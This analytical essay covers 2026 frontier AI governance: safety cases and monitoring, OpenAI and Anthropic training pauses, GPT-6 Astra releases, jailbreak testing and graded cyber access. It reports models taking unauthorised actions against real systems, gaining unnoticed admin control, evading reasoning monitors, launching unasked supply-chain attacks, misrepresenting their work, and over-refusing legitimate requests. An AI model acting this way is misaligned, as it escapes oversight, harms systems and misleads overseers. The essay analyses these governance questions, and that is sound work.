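OpenAI's new requirements cover frontier models in general, including those below the Critical threshold. One requirement is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

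According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model works as an agent, including RL experiments and evaluations.

A safety case has to connect the test results to a conclusion. For an RL run, developers might argue that the model is unlikely to try to leave its environment, that the isolation would probably hold if it did try, and that monitors would probably catch it if it got out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 1-in-100 chance of trying at some point in the run, the isolation then has a 1-in-20 chance of failing, and the monitors then have a 1-in-10 chance of missing the escape. Multiplying these gives a 1-in-20,000 chance of an undetected escape.

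The multiplication is only valid if the 1-in-10 figure still applies to a model that tries to escape. A model that has learned to hide its intentions is probably more likely to try and harder to monitor. If the monitors miss half of such a model's escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 4,000. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore look for a single cause that could defeat several protections at once. OpenAI evaluates part of this as "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

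The safety reviews between stages, which OpenAI described on November 18, have to weigh different protections each time. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment, and it now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. During internal deployment, according to ITHome, staff can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. Safe behaviour in isolation does not show that a model will be safe with this access, so the review before internal deployment has to examine much more than how the model behaved in training.

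OpenAI also requires monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is in effect another capability threshold, set well below Critical and defined by comparison with an existing model. It is easy to apply to a model that is clearly stronger than Sol, but would be harder to apply to a small model that was better at hacking and worse at everything else.

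The monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This rule applies the "cannot rule out" argument to a single training run, and puts the burden of proof on those who want the run to continue.

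The procedure did not work as intended in September. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for more than two hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which ITHome reports can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That should prevent another two-hour delay, but only if a person or monitor gives the instruction promptly.

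OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing used to run the model, though this varies widely between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a 20% increase in computing during development, which is too high, because training also involves adjusting the weights. If a run uses 70% of its computing to generate the model's attempts and 30% to adjust the weights, monitoring adds 20% of 70%, or 14%. On the same hardware, a 100-day run would then take 114 days, a delay as long as the two-week pause. Over several years, continuous monitoring could slow OpenAI more than all of its announced pauses.

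### Anthropic's pause and its pretraining delay

Anthropic had also paused some training over the summer. Nolan (2026) calls it the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. In July, the company disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced these measures on August 31.

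Anthropic also paused some training because of incidents, and its response was much like OpenAI's. It told Axios that it used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers security tasks, and stopped product teams from developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", which Anthropic set itself.

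The company made its second decision for a different reason. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. He said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic didn't present it as the result of a threshold either.

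Delaying pretraining does little to prevent accidents like the one in July, because a model in pretraining has no tools to attack anything. But there are good reasons to do some safety work before pretraining starts. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so better security helps most if it comes first. Anthropic is changing its pretraining data to improve alignment, and a model can't benefit from those changes if it has already finished pretraining. According to Mathur, Anthropic is also assessing how major changes to its algorithms would affect safety and monitoring before it adopts them.

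Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of this work overlaps with what its policy calls for once AI can automate AI research, a threshold Anthropic told investors it might soon meet, so the delay could also help it prepare.

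Anthropic is also trying a shorter wait at a later stage. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research intended to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for alignment and security research, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The wait gives staff some time to study a model before using it to build the next one, but they will have to decide which research counts as safety work, and a better training method can easily improve both safety and capabilities.

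Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. The objection has mattered more since February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

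### Whether the pauses were long enough

The pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training during its August restrictions, and Anthropic kept improving and selling its existing models during the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

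Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner defended OpenAI's approach. She argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. On this view, the right length for a pause depends on how long meeting those standards takes, so eleven days can be enough in one case and six months too short in another. Similarly, if the danger comes from models that use tools, a company can reasonably stop those runs and let others continue.

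Toner's standard is better than counting days, but it isn't clear that OpenAI met it in August. The company restarted its largest RL run on August 28 after weeks of work on isolation and monitoring, and 23 days later another model got past its restrictions. The September incident did much less harm than the July one, and the monitoring did raise an alert. But some of the protections meant to justify the restart had failed within a month. OpenAI responded with a broader pause and used attacking agents to test its environments, finding weaknesses that the August work had missed.

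After the September incident, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and turn training back on. The agents' tests and the decision to cut off internet access suggest that OpenAI did more than repair one fault, but outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

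### Who decides when a pause ends

In its notice of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood on the models' behaviour. None of them could decide when training would resume. Under the early frameworks METR compared that provide for halting development, the developer likewise judges when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

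Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up by delaying training. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security work is good enough. A company could announce a delay that it needed anyway because its data or computers weren't ready.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's delay was real. The company had already told prospective investors, in a filing of October 26, that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. However, the filing doesn't show how far the delay set Anthropic back. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago. If so, six weeks would be worth about twelve weeks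 of progress at the old pace, but Anthropic can still improve its existing models with RL in that time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is a poor measure of the delay's cost, because investors who had read the filing already knew about the delay and funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day.

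Both companies say their pauses set them back. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Infocom reports that it later described the pause of its most capable models as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These claims are plausible, but they also explain why outsiders worry, because a developer that loses more by pausing is under more pressure to decide that its safeguards are ready.

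In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei, its CEO, wants to slow. A leader can benefit from limits that hold its rivals back, but this is a weaker reason to distrust Anthropic's own delay, because that delay gives rivals time to catch up.

Amodei largely agrees with his critics' main point, that self-regulation is not enough. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The law he proposes would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model, and would let regulators stop the training if they found the risk unacceptable. WPXI quotes his plan for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds"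 unless safety and security improve to match. In August, a regulator with that power could have decided whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough, although it would have needed staff who could test them.

Companies can make their decisions easier to check without waiting for a law. OpenAI listed the kinds of evidence it wanted before restarting its largest run, but it did not say what results would be good enough. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but he also does not specify what would be good enough. Anthropic could write down now which security tests it has to pass and ask METR, whose staff already work inside the company, to report in January whether it passed them.

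## Decisions on release and on who gets access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had already released three GPT-5.6 models that it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology, with safeguards it said it had adapted to each model's abilities. Crossing a threshold seldom prevents a model's release. The developer has to decide how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and whether to accept it. It can then release the whole model, release only some of its abilities, give it only to some people, or wait.

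### When safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fully minimising the risk from a model would mean keeping it switched off, so "sufficiently" must allow some risk, but the framework sets no numerical limit on how much.

OpenAI's staff first write a threat model, which describes who could cause severe harm with the model and how. They choose safeguards for each route to harm, try to defeat those safeguards, and put the results in a Safeguards Report. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of this report without the details that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the full version, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

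The framework doesn't require a calculation, but a simple one helps to show what the company is judging:

remaining risk = attempts at misuse × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a success leads to severe harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, the safeguards let 1% through, and one success in 10,000 leads to a disaster. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year. If a stronger model makes each success ten times as likely to lead to a disaster, the risk rises to 1 in 100. The company can bring it back down by letting through only 0.1% of attempts, or by limiting access so that people make only 100 attempts. Better safeguards and tighter access can partly substitute for each other.

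Anthropic's version 2.2 policy required the protections on a model over the threshold to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The company was therefore judging how strong the protections were rather than how much harm might still get past them. Since version 3.0, its Risk Reports have combined capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgement of risk, which is closer to OpenAI's approach. This allows a strong safeguard in one place to make up for a weakness in another, but makes it harder to say in advance what would fail.

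### Stopping people from misusing Astra

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could lead to severe cyber harm. Someone could use the model for an attack, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second could happen before release as well as after it.

OpenAI planned for three disasters that misuse could cause: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of power plants or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Its staff asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money needed to cause each one. They also considered attackers who split the work into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts.

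Astra's own refusals are the first protection. OpenAI tested them with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks (95% interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections that its customers encounter.

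The comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI had AI systems write the prompts and instructed them to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The effect is more obvious in biology, where Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk jailbreaks and Astra 97.3%. The prompts were likely to work on a model like Sol, so its result doesn't mean that it answers nearly every dangerous biology question. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether Astra had learned more than how to recognise its training examples.

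Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, and an attacker can keep trying. The table shows how many attempts they need for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The last two rows use invented figures for the classifiers.

| Protection | Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 41% | 6 |
| Astra alone | 8.5% | 34 |
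| Astra, with classifiers that stop half of the rest | 4.25% | 69 |
| Astra, with classifiers that stop nine-tenths of the rest | 0.85% | 351 |

Thirty-four attempts would take an afternoon, so Astra's refusals alone can't protect against a determined attacker. The last row looks much better, but a prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifiers. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that both fail on the same prompt.

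Attempts are not really independent, though. Some attackers may never find a prompt that works, while others may find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works on many different requests, which they can reuse and share. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Every failed attempt also gives OpenAI a chance to notice the attacker. If OpenAI closes the account after one failed attempt in ten, on average, an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 48% chance of getting one answer before losing the account. If it closes the account after half of the failed attempts, the chance falls to about 16%. Attackers can open new accounts, but that takes time and may give OpenAI more evidence about them. A serious attack also needs more than one forbidden answer. With an 8.5% success rate, an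 attacker who needed twenty answers would have to make about 235 attempts on average.

OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together by repeating old jailbreaks, varying them and searching for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations didn't produce a successful exploit on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against those. OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which gave them a large advantage over an outsider. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards with less information and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which require the jailbreak to leave the model able to do the work. These results are fairly good evidence that jailbreaking Astra is hard. But OpenAI's search succeeded after all the earlier training and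 testing, so attackers will probably find jailbreaks too, and the safeguards also depend on how quickly OpenAI can respond to them.

OpenAI also held back some of Astra's abilities. *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, by Thurrott, quotes the company saying that defenders could use the launch version for secure code review and patching, but that it would refuse more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw. Astra also refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

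### Stopping Astra from acting on its own

OpenAI had good reason to worry about what Astra might do unprompted. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice right away.

The main argument for releasing Astra was that the finished model behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and the monitors can pause a task if they detect a serious problem. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex may be able to review what happened and resume the task, but a task running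 through the API stops.

The monitoring has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work, so Astra can do damage before the monitors react. For some API requests that carry no lasting record of the conversation, the system can't connect one step with the next or pause the task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

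OpenAI therefore released a model that was harder to monitor because it believed the model would misbehave less often. That is a reasonable trade if the evidence of good behaviour is strong. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised that part of the system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

Less than three weeks later, AISI published results from another setting. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives figures for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Astra completed such an attack,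 unasked and against targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

In OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after the forbidden targets. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned to respect one kind of boundary and not another. Completing an attack also depends on skill, not just willingness. If both models had started an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had finished a fifth of its attacks while Astra finished nearly all, the results would look much like AISI's. In that case Astra would be no more reckless than Sol, but it would do more damage because it is better at finishing attacks.

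AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so its figures don't measure how often the public version attacks anyone. But they weaken the claim that Astra's training made it safer than Sol, which the argument relied on to make up for weaker monitoring. For 25 days, customers were deciding whether to give Astra access to their systems without being able to see the result. The American government had a chance to object earlier. According to Yeni Şafak, Sam Altman said that Astra had been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures.

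### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra

On September 28, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable (*OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*). In testing, the model misrepresented its actions more often than earlier models and used outside tools without asking.

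These are alignment failures, and Jain did not mention a capability threshold. OpenAI had released a model rated Critical three weeks earlier, so another Critical rating alone would not have been a reason to stop. But weaker alignment matters more once customers connect a model to their email, files and databases, because OpenAI can then rely less on isolation to contain the model.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Suppose a model is repairing a program and finds that it lacks permission to read a database. It can stop and ask, look for a solution that doesn't need the database, or find and use somebody's password. Training that rewards only finished tasks discourages stopping to ask and may encourage using the password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and that improvement may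 have made it worse at staying within scope.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives better evidence of why the model passed than *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement, which opens with performance and price. In the system card passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

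The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI brought the model back to a standard it had already accepted, and then added protections. It expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing.

This explanation is not quite complete. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse at this, or perhaps its failure to stay within scope decided the matter. OpenAI may also have become willing to accept a little more of the fault in a model that was otherwise ready. Jain's statement didn't include a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

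A similar score is also weaker evidence than it was for GPT-6 Astra, because the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem to get harder. The new model was also easier to jailbreak in some respects, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests.

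Willison (2026) quotes a complaint that gives a little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra handles the trade-off that Jain described. The developer Theo Browne had asked the model to make a new level for a computer game. Two hours in, it stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer should write to. Stopping to ask is safer than exceeding its authority, but the question is useless if the user can't understand it.

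GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 framework, that rating adds no condition for release. This makes some sense for one of the dangers OpenAI describes, in which a model corrupts research by changing test results or the code that produces them. That danger is greatest inside OpenAI, where the model can affect its successors, so keeping the model from customers would do little to reduce the danger.

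### Different access for different people

Developers can also give only some people access to a dangerous capability, which is called graded access. They do this by restricting who can use the model, or by offering the same model with different safeguards for different users.

In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's launch to that restricted release. Business Today reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on September 30.

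Anthropic took the second approach with Fable 5, which is public, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. This lets it sell most of the model's abilities widely while keeping the most dangerous ones for a few users. But the public version's safety depends on its safeguards, because the model still has the dangerous abilities.

OpenAI combined the two approaches for Astra. Approved participants in Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, got the model on September 3. Other paying customers followed, except those on the cheapest plan, and free users got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The limited set of organisations that got the model first still had full safeguards. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, then planned to extend them through a level called Daybreak Blue.

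| Access | What users get | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | a model with no general release | organisations that Anthropic selects |
| Claude Fable 5 | the full safeguards | the public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | the same weights with fewer safeguards | vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | code review and patching | most paying customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | also proof-of-concept exploits and authorised attack exercises | approved organisations and individuals |
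| GPT-6.2 Astra, Daybreak Red | fewer refusals in cybersecurity | a smaller group that needs separate approval |

Astra will do much more cyber work with Daybreak Blue than with standard safeguards. Its completion rate on OpenAI's test tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit rose from 2.4% to 92%, and its rate on authorised attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, so approved users still can't use all of the model's abilities.

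Organisations can apply to Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Anyone using Daybreak Blue must turn on extra account security. OpenAI is also taking steps to limit access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. Its equivalent programme for biology is open only to vetted organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and the intended research.

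In all of these programmes the developer chooses the users. Governments have some influence, but the examples so far don't amount to a system. The White House reviewed Astra voluntarily, and Semafor reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed a ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out. A defence ministry can refuse to use a model itself, but that doesn't let it decide which hospitals or banks may use one.

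### Giving defenders a head start

The main argument for graded access is that it gives defenders time to act before attackers have an equally good model. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers. If the maintainers get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before anyone exploits them.

The head start ends, at the latest, when a comparable open-weight model appears. An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, so anyone can run it and train away its refusals. The best open-weight models are estimated to lag the best closed ones by about four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Counting from September 3, an open-weight model as good as Astra at these tasks would appear between early January and early April 2027.

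The lag before attackers get the open-weight model has to cover more than the search for flaws. Suppose a company waits a month for approval, spends two weeks searching its software, and needs three months to write and test the fixes. Its customers take another month to install them, so the whole process takes five and a half months. With a seven-month lag, they finish six weeks before attackers get the model. With a four-month lag, attackers have six weeks to use the flaws. In this example, quicker approval would help as much as a better model.

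The number of flaws may be a bigger problem. To fix all 588 Linux kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited, the kernel's maintainers would have to deal with 84 to 147 a month for four to seven months, on top of their other work. Astra can write patches as well as exploits, and OpenAI asked it to patch the flaws it had found in testing, but somebody still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. If developers give defenders a model without also helping maintainers with this work, the main effect may be to add to the known flaws waiting to be fixed.

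The benefit also depends on whether a model helps defence more than attack. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued for broad access partly because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. It warned that this opportunity for defenders might narrow as models got better at attacking. Astra was much better at attacking, and OpenAI restricted access to it, still with the aim of helping defenders. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told Axios that the new abilities would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, but could also make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards.

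The lag is only a rough guide to how long defenders have. An open-weight model could match Astra on average and still fail at the hardest exploits, which would give defenders more time. Attackers could also start earlier by jailbreaking the original model or by using another company's model with weaker safeguards. Other developers can shorten the lag by training their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This is another drawback of wide access, because every customer can collect answers. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

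### Who loses from graded access

Graded access can leave the weakest organisations exposed longest. A large bank has security staff who can apply to Daybreak, run the model and act on the results, but a small hospital may have no such staff. The hospital still benefits when someone else finds a flaw in software it uses and the maker issues a fix, but it gets no help with programs written only for itself or with old equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. A fix can even put organisations that are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Defenders in countries that OpenAI considers high-risk have the same problem, although their hospitals are no less vulnerable.

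It seems that giving everyone access at once would not have protected the hospital either, since attackers could have used the model well and the hospital could not. But a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software could use the model very well and protect millions of people. A programme that puts defence first should therefore approve such people early, even if they will never be important customers.

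A developer also has commercial reasons to favour some partners. Early access to the best model is valuable well beyond cybersecurity, and a company may give it to a large customer, an investor or a business it hopes to sign up. Nothing in the Daybreak terms shows that OpenAI has done this, and large technology companies often deserve early access because so many people use their software. But when the company selling the model also chooses the partners, outsiders cannot easily check its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing how many applicants they accept and reject in each sector, and by letting an outside body hear appeals.

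Every additional user also increases the chance of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance in a year of losing control of an account. With 20 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 87%. OpenAI's threat model includes hijacked accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak users and block the most dangerous requests. The damage from a stolen account is easier to limit than the damage from stolen weights, because OpenAI can close the account. But a thief might need only a few hours to get a working exploit, and would still have it after the account was closed.

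All of these restrictions also stop people from doing legitimate work. OpenAI said before Astra's launch that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt long tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity. If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. For every malicious request it blocks, it will also block about a hundred legitimate ones.

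Some of those people can apply for trusted access, but others will use a less capable model or leave the flaw unfixed. The safeguards hinder defenders most by restricting proof-of-concept exploits. Defenders use these to show which flaws in a long list an attacker could really use, and therefore which to fix first. With its standard safeguards, Astra almost never writes them, so a security team without Daybreak Blue can get help with patching but has to find another way to decide which flaws to patch first.

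## Capability judgements in partnership agreements

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). For almost seven years, a judgement about what a model could do might have deprived Microsoft of some of the most valuable technology it had helped to fund. Other businesses usually have less to lose, because they can buy another developer's model if they lose access to one.

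### What Microsoft bought in 2019

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing. OpenAI could have built a product to cover its costs, but it thought this would change its focus. Instead, it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, while OpenAI kept control of AGI itself, which its charter says should benefit all of humanity. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' public statements.

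Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the decision belonged to its board. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2025 and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to its mission. In the joke, the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to those terms.

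### AGI as $100 billion in profit

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparing AI systems with people at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a contract dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test. According to Willison, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies have not published the contract, so it is unclear how far this test limited the OpenAI board's power to declare AGI.

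The test made some sense as protection for Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights while its technology was still unable to pay the investors back. But the reported wording requires only the "ability" to generate the profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast what the systems could earn, and the two companies had opposing interests in how high that forecast was.

Profit is also a poor measure of capability. If OpenAI built a system that could do most office work, but five rivals sold equally good ones at close to cost, OpenAI might never make $100 billion in profit. A much weaker programming assistant with few competitors could make $25 billion a year and pass the test in four years. A company that spends all its income on new computers makes no profit, however capable its models are. And a model that could break into hardened systems would not count towards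 the test unless OpenAI could make money from it.

### What the expert panel changed

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed new terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's licence now also covered models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to OpenAI's products. The table compares these terms with the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

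| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of the API through its Azure cloud | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | to 2032, including models after AGI | to 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until verified AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until verified AGI | to 2030, up to a total cap |
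| Limits on computing if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | until OpenAI declares AGI | not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a good financial reason to declare AGI early. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If its revenue were $50 billion a year (an invented figure), its share to Microsoft would be $10 billion, so getting AGI verified one month sooner would save it more than $800 million in payments. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of this through the value of its shares but still lost about 73 cents of every dollar. Microsoft had one modest reason to welcome a declaration, because the limits on its own computing would end.

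Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain from finding that its model was more capable, whereas a company applying a safety framework usually benefits from finding that its model is less capable. A company subject to both could therefore be tempted to test a model's research ability more thoroughly for the clause than for the safety framework.

Under the clause, Microsoft stood to lose billions of dollars if OpenAI overstated what a model could do, so it had a strong reason to look for flaws in OpenAI's evidence, and it had the lawyers and engineers to find them. Safety thresholds lack this advantage because no company loses that much money if OpenAI understates a danger.

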